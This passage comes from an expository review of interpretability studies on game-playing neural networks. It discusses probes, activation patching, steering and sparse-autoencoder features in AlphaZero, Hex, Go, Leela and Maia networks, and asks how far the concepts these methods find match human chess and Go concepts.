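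No particular score marks a concept as present, so McGrath and colleagues compare scores between layers and training steps, and regard a sharp rise as better evidence than any single value. These comparisons reveal little once scores are near their maximum. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes on an untrained network had a median accuracy of 65%. The median was 99.8% at the first checkpoint after training began and barely changed afterwards, so the probes could not track anything the network learned later. Probes that predict Stockfish's scores have more room to improve than probes that answer yes-or-no questions. Still, AlphaZero kept refining its openings for hundreds of thousands of steps after most of its concept scores had levelled off.

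### An engine's formulas and a master's concepts

Even perfect scores would show only that AlphaZero encodes Stockfish 8's formulas. Programmers chose those formulas because they were quick to compute and helped an engine win games when combined with a deep search. McGrath and colleagues point out that other engines, and other versions of Stockfish, would have given different values, and that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's. These differences matter most for king safety and threats, which call for judgement, and not at all for simple concepts like being in check, where everyone agrees on the answer.

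The study has no human benchmark for these concepts. If grandmasters rated the safety of both kings in the same 30,000 positions, their ratings would not match Stockfish's formula exactly either. If their ratings had an *r*² of 0.6 with the formula, a network that also scored 0.6 might agree closely with the grandmasters, or it might differ from the formula in a different way than they do. A probe trained on the grandmasters' ratings could distinguish these cases, but it would still measure what masters say about a position, not the chunks they recognise in it.

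The list of concepts also limits what the method can find. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes looking at a machine through human knowledge as a bias that restricts what people can discover. For instance, the 209 human concepts reveal little about how the second half of AlphaZero's network helps it choose good moves.

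## Probing networks for Hex, Go and search-free chess

A high probe score doesn't show how a program will play when the concept matters, so *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing stones permanently on a board of hexagonal cells. Black wins by joining the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain, White wins by joining the left and right edges, and draws are impossible.

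The program follows AlphaZero's method with a small network of eight layers. Another researcher, Andy Jones, had trained it by self-play on a nine-by-nine board. The player who moves first can always win Hex with perfect play. When it moved first and searched only 64 positions per move, the program won 92% of its games against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of this size.

### The bridge in Hex

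The bridge is one of the first patterns that Hex players learn. It consists of two stones of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to join the stones. The player can therefore count the stones as connected without using a move to join them in advance.

Lovering and colleagues took nine such patterns from players' guides. Seven concern connecting stones or blocking a connection. The other two concern cells that aren't worth a move. "Dead" cells can't affect the result whoever fills them, and "captured" cells are ones that one player can make dead whenever the opponent enters them.

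For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without it. The boards without it had the same stones in random places, so probes couldn't use the number of stones to detect the pattern. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer, then did the same with scrambled boards, rearranging the cells of every board in the same way. Scrambling doesn't change how well a linear probe can classify raw boards, because the order of its inputs doesn't matter. If probes do better on real boards, the advantage must come from the network's processing. This is one answer to Belinkov's concern about how to build a control for anything larger than a word, although some of the advantage may arise because the network handles nonsensical boards badly.

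Probes did better on the real boards. The advantage was small for two patterns called ladders, which run along the edge of the board and are easy to detect even after scrambling.

To test play, the researchers built 100 boards per pattern on which only the right moves would win. In a test of the bridge, Black's two stones are already linked to the top and bottom edges, and White is about to complete a chain between them. White plays in one of the two cells that could join Black's stones, and Black must play in the other or lose.

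### Correct play before encoding

The program began to pass these tests about halfway through training, at first only with the help of its search and later with the network's policy alone. The probes began to improve later than the test results, so for a while the program played bridges correctly although the probes had barely begun to detect them in its network.

A search can play a bridge without any concept of one by trying White's move, then Black's replies, and finding that one of them wins. Training then adjusts the policy to match the search's choices, and Lovering and colleagues suggest that this is how the network learns the pattern. Their measurements show the order of events, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

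Dead and captured cells show a different gap between a human concept and the program's play. Even at the end of training, the program filled such cells in about a quarter of the tests. The probes found these two concepts less clearly than most of the others, so the network may have learned them less well. But training also does little to discourage wasted moves, because it rewards winning regardless of how long the win takes. In one position that Black had effectively won, the researchers let the program play on 100 times, and it took more moves than necessary in 49 of them. Almost every move had a value close to 1. A human player would find this clumsy, but the extra moves did not reduce the program's reward.

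This is also why the researchers tested the other patterns on boards with only one winning reply. When the program had other ways to win, it passed these tests less often because it sometimes chose a longer one.

The researchers acknowledge that in all of the forced positions the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a program might pass the tests by detecting that threat without distinguishing a bridge from any other pattern. They also did not alter the network's activations to check whether it uses what the probes found.

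### The same pattern in different layers

A bridge in the middle of the board is useful later in the game, while a bridge that completes a chain between both edges wins at once. Although the pattern is the same, probes detected the mid-board bridges best in the network's middle layers and the winning bridges best in its last layers. Smaller networks with two and four layers gave similar results.

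Lovering and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Recognising an immediate win may take more layers because the network has to follow the chain across the whole board, or the last layers may hold the information most relevant to the next move. They see a similar division in McGrath and colleagues' plots for chess, where check is clearest in later layers and material imbalance in earlier ones. If this holds generally, probes for long-term strategic concepts should do worse near the end of a network, whether or not the network relied on those concepts in earlier layers.

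The Hex network also had to learn the layout of the board. It received the cells as a plain list, with no indication of which ones touch, whereas AlphaZero's chess network combines information from neighbouring squares by design. Lovering and colleagues compared the weights its first layer gives each cell. By the fifteenth of 20 saved stages of training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. This similarity began to increase about halfway through training, after play in the tests had started to improve. The network learned which cells touch at about the same time as it learned what a bridge is, whereas a person has to know which cells touch first.

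### Go terms from human commentary

Hex patterns have exact definitions, but many Go terms are vague. Players find the term *sente*, which means having the initiative, useful even though they have no agreed test for it, for example. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore took their labels from human commentators.

They used 9,524 games on full-sized boards, with 458,182 comments, from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players from 1994 to 2016. They picked the 30 most common Go terms and trained probes to predict, from a network's activations in a position, whether the comment on that position contained each term. They did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control.

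The Go study probed two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero and trained by reinforcement learning. The networks also differed in design and input. Only ELF OpenGo received earlier positions from the game, while the imitation network's input marked how many liberties each stone had.

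Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Meaning | Imitator | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
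| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Demand an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Terms for openings and corner play scored highest. These may be easy to predict because they occur early in the game, when few stones are on the board. Words with everyday meanings, such as "up" and "force", scored lowest.

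"Atari" and "eye" are basic to Go but scored much lower than "joseki", probably because of how commentators use the words. They often don't mention an eye that both players can see, and sometimes mention one that never appeared in the game. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect eyes, cuts, ladders and walls directly from the stones. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitator and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for terms in the comments. A low score for a word is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

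A high score can also mislead. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words accompany particular game situations. As a group, though, the Go terms were clearly more predictable than the control words, and more predictable from the trained imitator than from an untrained network of the same design.

The terms that were easy to read from one network were also easy to read from the other, with a correlation of 0.97. The reinforcement learner usually scored slightly higher, although only the imitator had learned from other players' games. The correlation gives some support to the idea that different learners arrive at similar concepts. But part of it must come from the comments, because both sets of probes had to predict the same inconsistent ones, and a word that commentators use carelessly will be hard to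 predict from any network.

In both networks, probes detected the rule-based patterns best in early layers and the commentators' terms best in later layers.

### Strategic themes in a chess network without search

A study of chess reached the opposite conclusion. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which has 270 million parameters and plays without search. They used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 chess positions that experts had grouped by theme, and chose six themes:

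- Advancing the pawns on the a, b and c files
- Advancing the pawns on the f, g and h files
- Control of the centre
- Knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away
- Open files and diagonals
- Pawn play in the centre

They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 with three methods. The "concept vector" method searches for a direction in the activations along which positions with a given theme score higher than positions without it. Logistic regression, the standard linear probe for yes-or-no questions, classifies each position separately. Both methods use the activations at a single place in the network's input. The third method, a small neural network, uses the activations across the whole input.

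In layers 2 and 5, the concept vectors reached about 80–85% accuracy for the clearest themes. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, with 50% expected from guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's processing is human-like in early layers but alien in late ones, and that playing well moves a network away from human concepts.

The concept vectors scored higher than logistic regression throughout, but the scoring method may explain the gap. Their training formula counts how often a position with the theme outranks one without it, which is an easier task than classifying each position separately. Suppose the two groups' scores form bell curves with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. Comparing pairs then gives 86% accuracy and classifying single positions gives 77%, although the information is the same. For the f, g and h pawns, the concept vectors scored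 85% and logistic regression scored 77%.

### Are the late layers alien?

The network takes a description of the position followed by a symbol for one possible move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. To choose a move, it evaluates each legal move in turn. The two linear probes use only the activations at the symbol for the move the network chose.

The Strategic Test Suite groups positions by the theme behind the best move, so the move alone often reveals the theme. If the network's move is a pawn push from g4 to g5, the position probably belongs under "advancing the f, g and h pawns". A probe could therefore learn to predict the theme from the symbol for the move, without any information about the rest of the board.

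In the early layers, the activations at this symbol probably still depend heavily on which move it is. By the end, the network has to use them to estimate the chance of winning. Probe accuracy could therefore fall even if the network had never encoded the themes. The scores fit this explanation. On standard chess, the concept vectors scored 83–86% on the four themes that name a pawn or a knight, but only 77–78% on centre control and open lines. Those four themes may also be easier to recognise for other reasons. A probe on the move's symbol before the first layer would help distinguish the explanations, but Lomasov and colleagues don't report this baseline or one from an untrained network.

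The third method, which reads the whole input, also did worse in later layers. This would be better evidence that the themes disappear if the method hadn't done badly everywhere, scoring 57–67% on standard chess. It could in principle have matched the logistic regression, which scored 71–82%, by using only the move's symbol, so its low scores must come partly from how it was trained, perhaps on too few examples.

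Even if the network did encode the themes early and lose them later, that would not show that its late layers use concepts foreign to human players. As McGrath and colleagues suggested for similar declines in AlphaZero, the network may use a concept and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't read. Neither would mean that its chess concepts conflict with human ones. A person can also use a knight outpost to decide that White is winning, then report only the conclusion.

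Some evidence from AlphaZero suggests that late layers can keep strategic information. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for 14 of the Strategic Test Suite's themes in the last part of the network. For each position, they used AlphaZero's search to generate its preferred line of play and a clearly worse one. They looked for a direction in the activations along which positions in the preferred line scored at least as high as those in the worse line. On held-out positions, this ordering held 92% of the time in the last layer before the network divides into its policy and value branches, and 90% in the policy branch.

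These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the search-free network, because Schut and colleagues compared better and worse continuations of the same position, while Lomasov and colleagues compared positions with and without a theme. AlphaZero also rates the positions in its preferred line as better, so a direction that tracked who was winning might pass the test for every theme. The results show that the late layers can separate good continuations from bad ones in these positions, but not that they still distinguish an outpost from an open file.

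A simpler test by the same researchers supports the idea that networks discard information. They checked whether late layers still encoded the presence of a given type of piece, such as a bishop. The score was 0.99 in the last shared layer and in the policy branch, but 0.95 in a later layer of the value branch. They speculate that the network no longer needs to represent individual pieces when it only has to estimate the result. The last layers of the search-free chess network have a similar task.

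In Go, the commentators' terms were clearest in later layers, which is another reason not to treat the decline as a general rule. In Hex, the best layer for detecting a pattern depended on how soon the pattern would matter. A failed search for six human themes is not enough to show that late layers rely on alien concepts. That would require finding what those layers compute and showing that it affects play and has no human equivalent.

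### How much accuracy fell in Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are little use. To build the first labelled set of its kind, they collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each theme, and had players rated above 2200 label them.

They report that accuracy fell by 10–20% when probes trained on standard chess had to classify these Chess960 positions, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their results show smaller drops. Each column below gives the percentage accuracy on standard chess, then on Chess960.

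| Theme | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Whole-input probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a, b, c pawns | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advancing f, g, h pawns | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
| Centre control | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
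| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

The drops range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. Only four of the 18 reach 10 points. If "10–20%" means a share of the original accuracy, the drops range from 2% to 15% and average about 10%, the bottom of the stated range. For centre control, logistic regression lost almost no accuracy. With concept vectors, accuracy on Chess960 stayed above 70% for every theme.

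### Did the network fail to transfer, or the probe?

A probe trained on standard chess can fail on Chess960 either because the network does not encode the theme when the pieces are in unusual places, or because it encodes the theme along a somewhat different direction in its activations from the one the probe learned.

Training new probes on Chess960 positions should help tell these apart. If the network still encodes the theme, a new probe should find it. When Lomasov and colleagues tried this, the new probes did worse than the old ones in nine of 18 cases. For knight outposts, logistic regression scored 58.9% when trained on Chess960 and 67.9% when trained on standard chess. The researchers infer that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret.

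But each theme had only 40 Chess960 positions, and the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing in each round, which left 32 examples to train a probe with more than a thousand weights. The Strategic Test Suite has 100 positions per theme, so the old probes may have done better only because they had more examples. The whole-input probe, by contrast, did better on all six themes after training on Chess960, which would suggest that the information was there and the old probe had failed to transfer.

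Different experts also chose and labelled the two sets of positions, and they might disagree about what counts as a good example of centre control. If the experts who labelled the Chess960 positions had also labelled a new set of standard positions, the researchers could have measured how much accuracy falls because of the change of experts alone. They could also have probed an untrained network. If its probes lost just as much accuracy on Chess960, the loss would not be evidence of anything the network learned in training. Without these baselines, we can't tell whether the network or the probe failed.

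It is also unclear whether the network memorised openings. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from its training data, so it saw each common opening position only a few times. They consider memorisation an unlikely explanation for its strong play early in the game. It could still have learned patterns typical of standard chess, such as a castled king behind its pawns, without remembering particular positions.

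### Play in Chess960, by networks and people

The effect on play can be measured without probes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on most of the same positions, but to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. Its training data included no Chess960 starting positions, and nothing prevented it from choosing illegal moves. Even so, 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 were legal, compared with 99.9% in standard chess.

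Its strategy suffered more than its grasp of the rules. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, losing about 240 rating points relative to its opponents. Yet on the chess site Lichess, where it played people as well as programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games, while people rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they get worse at Chess960 too. They didn't test this, and they couldn't control who played against their network.

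The suggestion fits Bilalić and colleagues' finding that specialists perform about 200 rating points better in their own openings. The network's rating fell by a similar amount, though the two figures come from different rating scales and different changes to the game.

A drop in Chess960 therefore doesn't by itself count against human-like concepts. A better test would be to have masters sort the same standard and Chess960 positions by theme, without seeing the labels. If their agreement with the labels also fell by seven or eight points, the drop would be a similarity between the network and the masters.

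## Interventions and unsupervised features

Researchers change some of a network's activations and check whether its moves change, to test whether it uses the concepts that probes can detect. They also find concepts that nobody thought to look for by splitting the activations into recurring patterns and then working out what each pattern means.

Most of this work examines versions of Leela Chess Zero built as transformers, the design behind most language models. These networks keep a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, attention heads copy information from some squares to others, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each square separately. Researchers can therefore investigate what information the network stores at a given square and where it came from.

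### Activation patching

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network considers future moves when it plays without search. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each side's moves separately, the rook move is the third. Their method, activation patching, has four steps:

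1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, and record the network's activations for the changed position.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations on one square in one layer with those from the changed position. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much less likely the network is to play the correct move.

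If replacing the activations on h4 makes the network less likely to play the knight to g6, those activations held information the network needed for that move.

Jenner and colleagues wanted to rule out simple rules of thumb. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not, about 22,500 out of 900,000. They also chose changes to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's.

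They measured the effects in log odds, log [*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

In later layers, the most important square is the one where the first move lands. One attention head in layer 12 helps explain this shift. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, that control how much information passes between them. Zeroing only the weight from the third move's square to the first move's lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

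Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece. If the third move is a rook move, the heads that follow rook moves could compute what the rook would do from its new square. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square that piece moves to. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

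Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given where the first move landed. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

Patching h4 replaces everything the network stores there, including facts about the current position, so the first result alone could mean only that h4 is an important square. The piece-specific result is harder to explain without look-ahead. However, the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Leela therefore looks ahead in some tactical positions, but the experiments don't show how often it does this in an ordinary game.

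### Comparison with human calculation

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer solutions. The fifth move's square affected the network's choice in most kinds of puzzle, and probes could find some information about the seventh move, though not accurately. This is about as far ahead as the longest lines that de Groot's grandmasters spoke aloud.

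However, the network seems to calculate differently from a person. A player can spend twenty minutes on a hard position and return to a line that seemed to fail, while the network uses the same 15 layers for every position. It also appears to handle several lines at once. In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, Cruz found that disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other.

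Leela may also differ from human players in how it handles the opponent's replies. A person calculating a sacrifice has to consider how the opponent will respond. Probes could find the opponent's moves in Leela's activations, but patching a reply's square had no significant direct effect when the reply landed on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Hiding the opponent's best defence also wouldn't make an attack look worse.

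The network's methods vary with the type of position. The head in layer 12 matters much more when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz's results therefore point more to a collection of related mechanisms, some specialised for sacrifices, than to a general procedure like the search algorithm that uses the network.

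### Steering, and solutions that the network discards

Patching copies activations from another position. Steering instead adds a chosen direction **v** to the activations **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where α sets the strength and its sign determines whether the change strengthens or weakens whatever **v** represents.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used steering to investigate puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong even though one of its middle layers produces the correct move. They fed the activations from each layer directly into the output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the move was correct at a middle layer but wrong at the final layer. Many of these puzzles were forced checkmates. Patching and probes showed that look-ahead was still working in them, and in 97% the network's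 value output rated the correct move above the one it chose.

The rejected moves were mostly checks and captures, often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues measured this preference with Stockfish 8's scores for king safety and threats. For a score *c*, they calculated the average change that a layer's preferred moves would produce:

Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)],

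where *p*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

They then found the direction in the activations that would most change this preference and steered the network away from caution. The best setting, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, raised its score on 10,000 ordinary puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering also recovered 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles whose solutions the network had found and then discarded. Steering along random directions helped much less.

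This is some of the best evidence that a human concept describes a cause of the network's choices. But Sandmann and colleagues chose the direction because it would make the final moves less cautious, so that effect was expected. Their discovery was that less caution led to correct solutions. The network might still have no single internal quantity for "the opponent's threats", and instead have many tendencies that together favour safe moves.

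The mistakes resemble the Einstellung effect, because a habit that usually works prevents a better move. But the chess masters who missed the shorter checkmate seemed never to find it, whereas the network found the better move and then rejected it.

### Splitting activations into features

Steering requires a direction, which researchers have so far had to derive from a concept they already knew. They could instead look at single activations, or "neurons", but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons.

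Suppose a network has two neurons. An attack on the queen adds (1, 0) to their activations, an attack on the rook adds (0, 1) and a check adds (−1, −1). Each neuron responds to two of the three events, so neither has a simple meaning. The three events would cancel out if they happened at once, but the arrangement works because this is rare.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original directions. It is a small extra network that turns the activations **h** into a much longer list of feature strengths **f**, most of them zero, and then uses the list to rebuild the activations:

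**f** = max(0, *E***h** + **a**), **ĥ** = *D***f** + **b**.

Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants **a** and **b** to minimise

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, a single feature for check best describes (−1, −1). Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, which a researcher can use for steering.

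A transcoder has a similar structure, but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step in the network's computation as well as what the network stores. Researchers do not specify what a feature should mean in either method. To name one, they usually look at the positions that activate it most strongly.

### What Lin and colleagues found in Leela

Lin and colleagues applied transcoders to the MLPs of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, and a similar method called Lorsa to its attention layers. Each method produced 16,384 features per layer, at most 30 of which could be active on any one square.

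Three chess players, rated roughly 1000, 2000 and 2100, scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistent its activations were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, Lorsa features 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05. The players didn't know which type they were scoring, so this is good evidence that the features are easier to read than neurons. They also rated the features' complexity, which averaged only 2.25 for transcoders and 2.54 for Lorsa. A feature that always responds to enemy knights is perfectly consistent, but finding one is little evidence that the network shares a master's ideas.

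Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for a selection of 21 features and checked them against the board. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. These are some of the results:

| Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Holds an enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
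| Own queen or rook can give check from it | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Own rook or queen will fall after a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Enemy queen threatens checkmate on it | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Same colour as the own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The simplest rules fit best. For the enemy queen's mating threats, a third of the activations don't fit the rule, and the feature misses nine threats in ten. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network often divides a human concept among several narrower features, which would explain low recall. Confirming this would require finding the other features and showing that together they cover the missing threats. Without that evidence, the human name may describe only what the feature's strongest examples have in common. For example, the feature for the last rule in the table activates only on squares of the right colour, but on fewer than 10% of them, so something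 else must determine when it is active.

### A checkmate in one move

One position shows in more detail how the features affect a move. White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate, with support from a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. BT4 finds the best move in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here it gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It gave 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

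Lin and colleagues changed several features and measured the probability of the checkmate:

| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features carrying the bishop's influence from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the effect of those features | 0.7% |
| Copy the "defended by the enemy rook" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
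| Remove the pawn itself | 91.7% |

The bishop and rook features behave as a chess player would expect. If Black's rook defended h7, the queen's capture would no longer be mate, and the network becomes much less likely to play it. This meets the standard for showing that the network uses a concept, at least in this position. The drop to 0.7% is weaker evidence, because subtracting twice a feature's effect may create activations that never occur in play. McGrath and colleagues avoided such experiments for this reason.

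A human player who saw the mate would ignore the pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with it. Yet removing the pawn's feature makes the network almost certain to play the mate. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes White's queen and king seem secure, and the mate therefore less urgent. Their tests account for only a small part of the pawn's influence. Removing its feature raised the probability of mate by about 62 percentage points, while changing the feature they link to the queen's protection raised it by 3.6.

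In ordinary positions, the network's top two moves shared only about 7% of their most influential features. This fits Cruz's evidence that the network evaluates alternatives in parallel.

### Human data or playing strength?

Leela learned from games that programs played, so readable features don't require human games as training data. Networks that imitate people could still have more readable features. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison easier by using one transformer design both to imitate people and to play strongly. Maia-3 imitates human players and correctly predicts 57.1% of their moves on Lichess. Leela-CF learned from Leela's self-play games and improved the full engine by more than 100 Elo points. The Leela networks in the studies above have a closely related design.

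Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on two layers of Maia-3. They describe its features as highly interpretable, and many correspond to tactics such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that can't safely move because it shields another). They didn't train one on Leela-CF, so the studies of Maia-3 and Leela differ in features, layers and judges as well as in the networks' training data.

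The shared design could explain much of the readability. Because each set of activations belongs to a square, a researcher can see where on the board a feature is active. Monroe and colleagues couldn't make sense of some features from whole positions, but understood them once they knew the square. Lin and colleagues also used positions from human games to find Leela's features, and this choice may favour patterns that people recognise. A fair comparison would apply the same transcoder method to Maia-3 and Leela-CF, using the same positions and judges who didn't know which network a feature came from.

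Imitation networks can be set to play at a chosen rating, which allows another kind of test. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, an earlier network in the series, using over a million positions in which it blundered at a low rating but found the best move at a higher one. The paper probes the network for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by about half a percentage point across the ratings. The network still encoded the information it needed to avoid the blunder when it played at a low rating.

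This is less surprising given that Maia-2 processes the board through several layers before it receives the rating, so much of the information about threats may already be present by then. The concepts also depend only on the current position, and the probes' scores were close to their maximum.

At ratings below 1200, the network chose the best move in 14.4% of the test positions. Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept. Strengthening those features raised the network's score to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. When they instead retrained only the last step, which turns activations into moves, the score rose to 82.8%. The retraining shows that the necessary information was available, but the new output step might use it in ways the original never did. The result from strengthening the features is therefore better evidence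 that the original network can use these concepts.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* investigates where the computation happens in Maia-3. It removes each of 128 attention heads in turn, measures the effect *mᵢ* on a move's score, and calculates the average layer weighted by these effects:

Σ *mᵢ* × layer*ᵢ* / Σ *mᵢ*.

Between requested ratings of 700 and 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks of the king and queen, and about half a layer deeper for forks by other pieces. The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders, so the shift isn't specific to tactics. In altered versions of the knight fork positions, where the same knight move attacked only the king or only the queen, the shifts were 0.40 and 0.34 layers, which add up to less than the shift for the fork. The network may therefore treat a fork as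 more than two separate attacks, as players do when they give it a name. The shifts were similar for mates in one, two and three moves, so the shift doesn't seem to depend on how far ahead the network has to look.

In these imitation networks, requesting a higher rating mainly changes how and where the network uses its concepts, while the concepts that probes can detect stay much the same. Playing strength could still affect which concepts a network learns, since both studies change a setting in a finished network, whereas Leela reached its strength through different training.

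### Professional players judge Go patterns

In the chess studies, researchers mostly named features themselves or with help from club players. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Zhou, Tang and colleagues worked with professional Go players as co-authors to study the value network of KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. They removed stones from the board, rather than changing activations, and observed how the network's evaluation changed.

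If *v* is White's advantage according to the network, the joint effect of two stones A and B is

*I*(A, B) = *v*(both) − *v*(A only) − *v*(B only) + *v*(neither).

The interaction between two stones is zero if each contributes the same amount with or without the other. The same principle applies to larger groups. Zhou and colleagues chose ten stones in each position and evaluated all 1,024 ways of keeping or removing them, leaving the other stones in place. They also measured effects that occur when at least one stone in a group is present.

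A single position typically required 100 to 250 of these effects, too many for a person to learn from. The researchers looked for combinations of stones that occurred in many of them, and marked 50 with the professionals' guidance. They scored each combination by giving it a share of every effect that included all its stones. For example, a combination of three stones received three fifths of an effect that involved five.

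Some scores matched the professionals' judgement. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a group made the group's score worse for White, and the players considered that stone a low-value move. Other scores made no sense to them. In another game, one group of three stones scored 1.00 in White's favour, while a group that shared two of those stones scored 1.15 in Black's favour. These differences are large, since a score of 1 on the network's log-odds scale raises the chance of winning an even game from 50% to 73%.

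The disagreements may reflect information in KataGo that professionals lack, but the method could also have produced them. Removing stones creates positions that would never arise in a game, and the network's evaluations may be unreliable there. Zhou and colleagues had to correct for one such problem, which occurred when one colour had many more stones than the other. They also adjusted the method to favour simple combinations. To show that a puzzling score reflects real information about the game, they would need to test whether it predicts good moves in normal positions that the professionals misjudge.

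The agreements are also uncertain because the professionals knew the network's scores when they explained them, and an expert can often find a reason why a stone is good or bad. Asking the professionals to rank the combinations before seeing the scores would have been a stronger test.

### The problem of selective labelling

People tend to describe the features they recognise and pass over the rest. If researchers publish twenty features that match chess concepts, readers may conclude that the network thinks like a human chess player, even if thousands of other features match no known concept.

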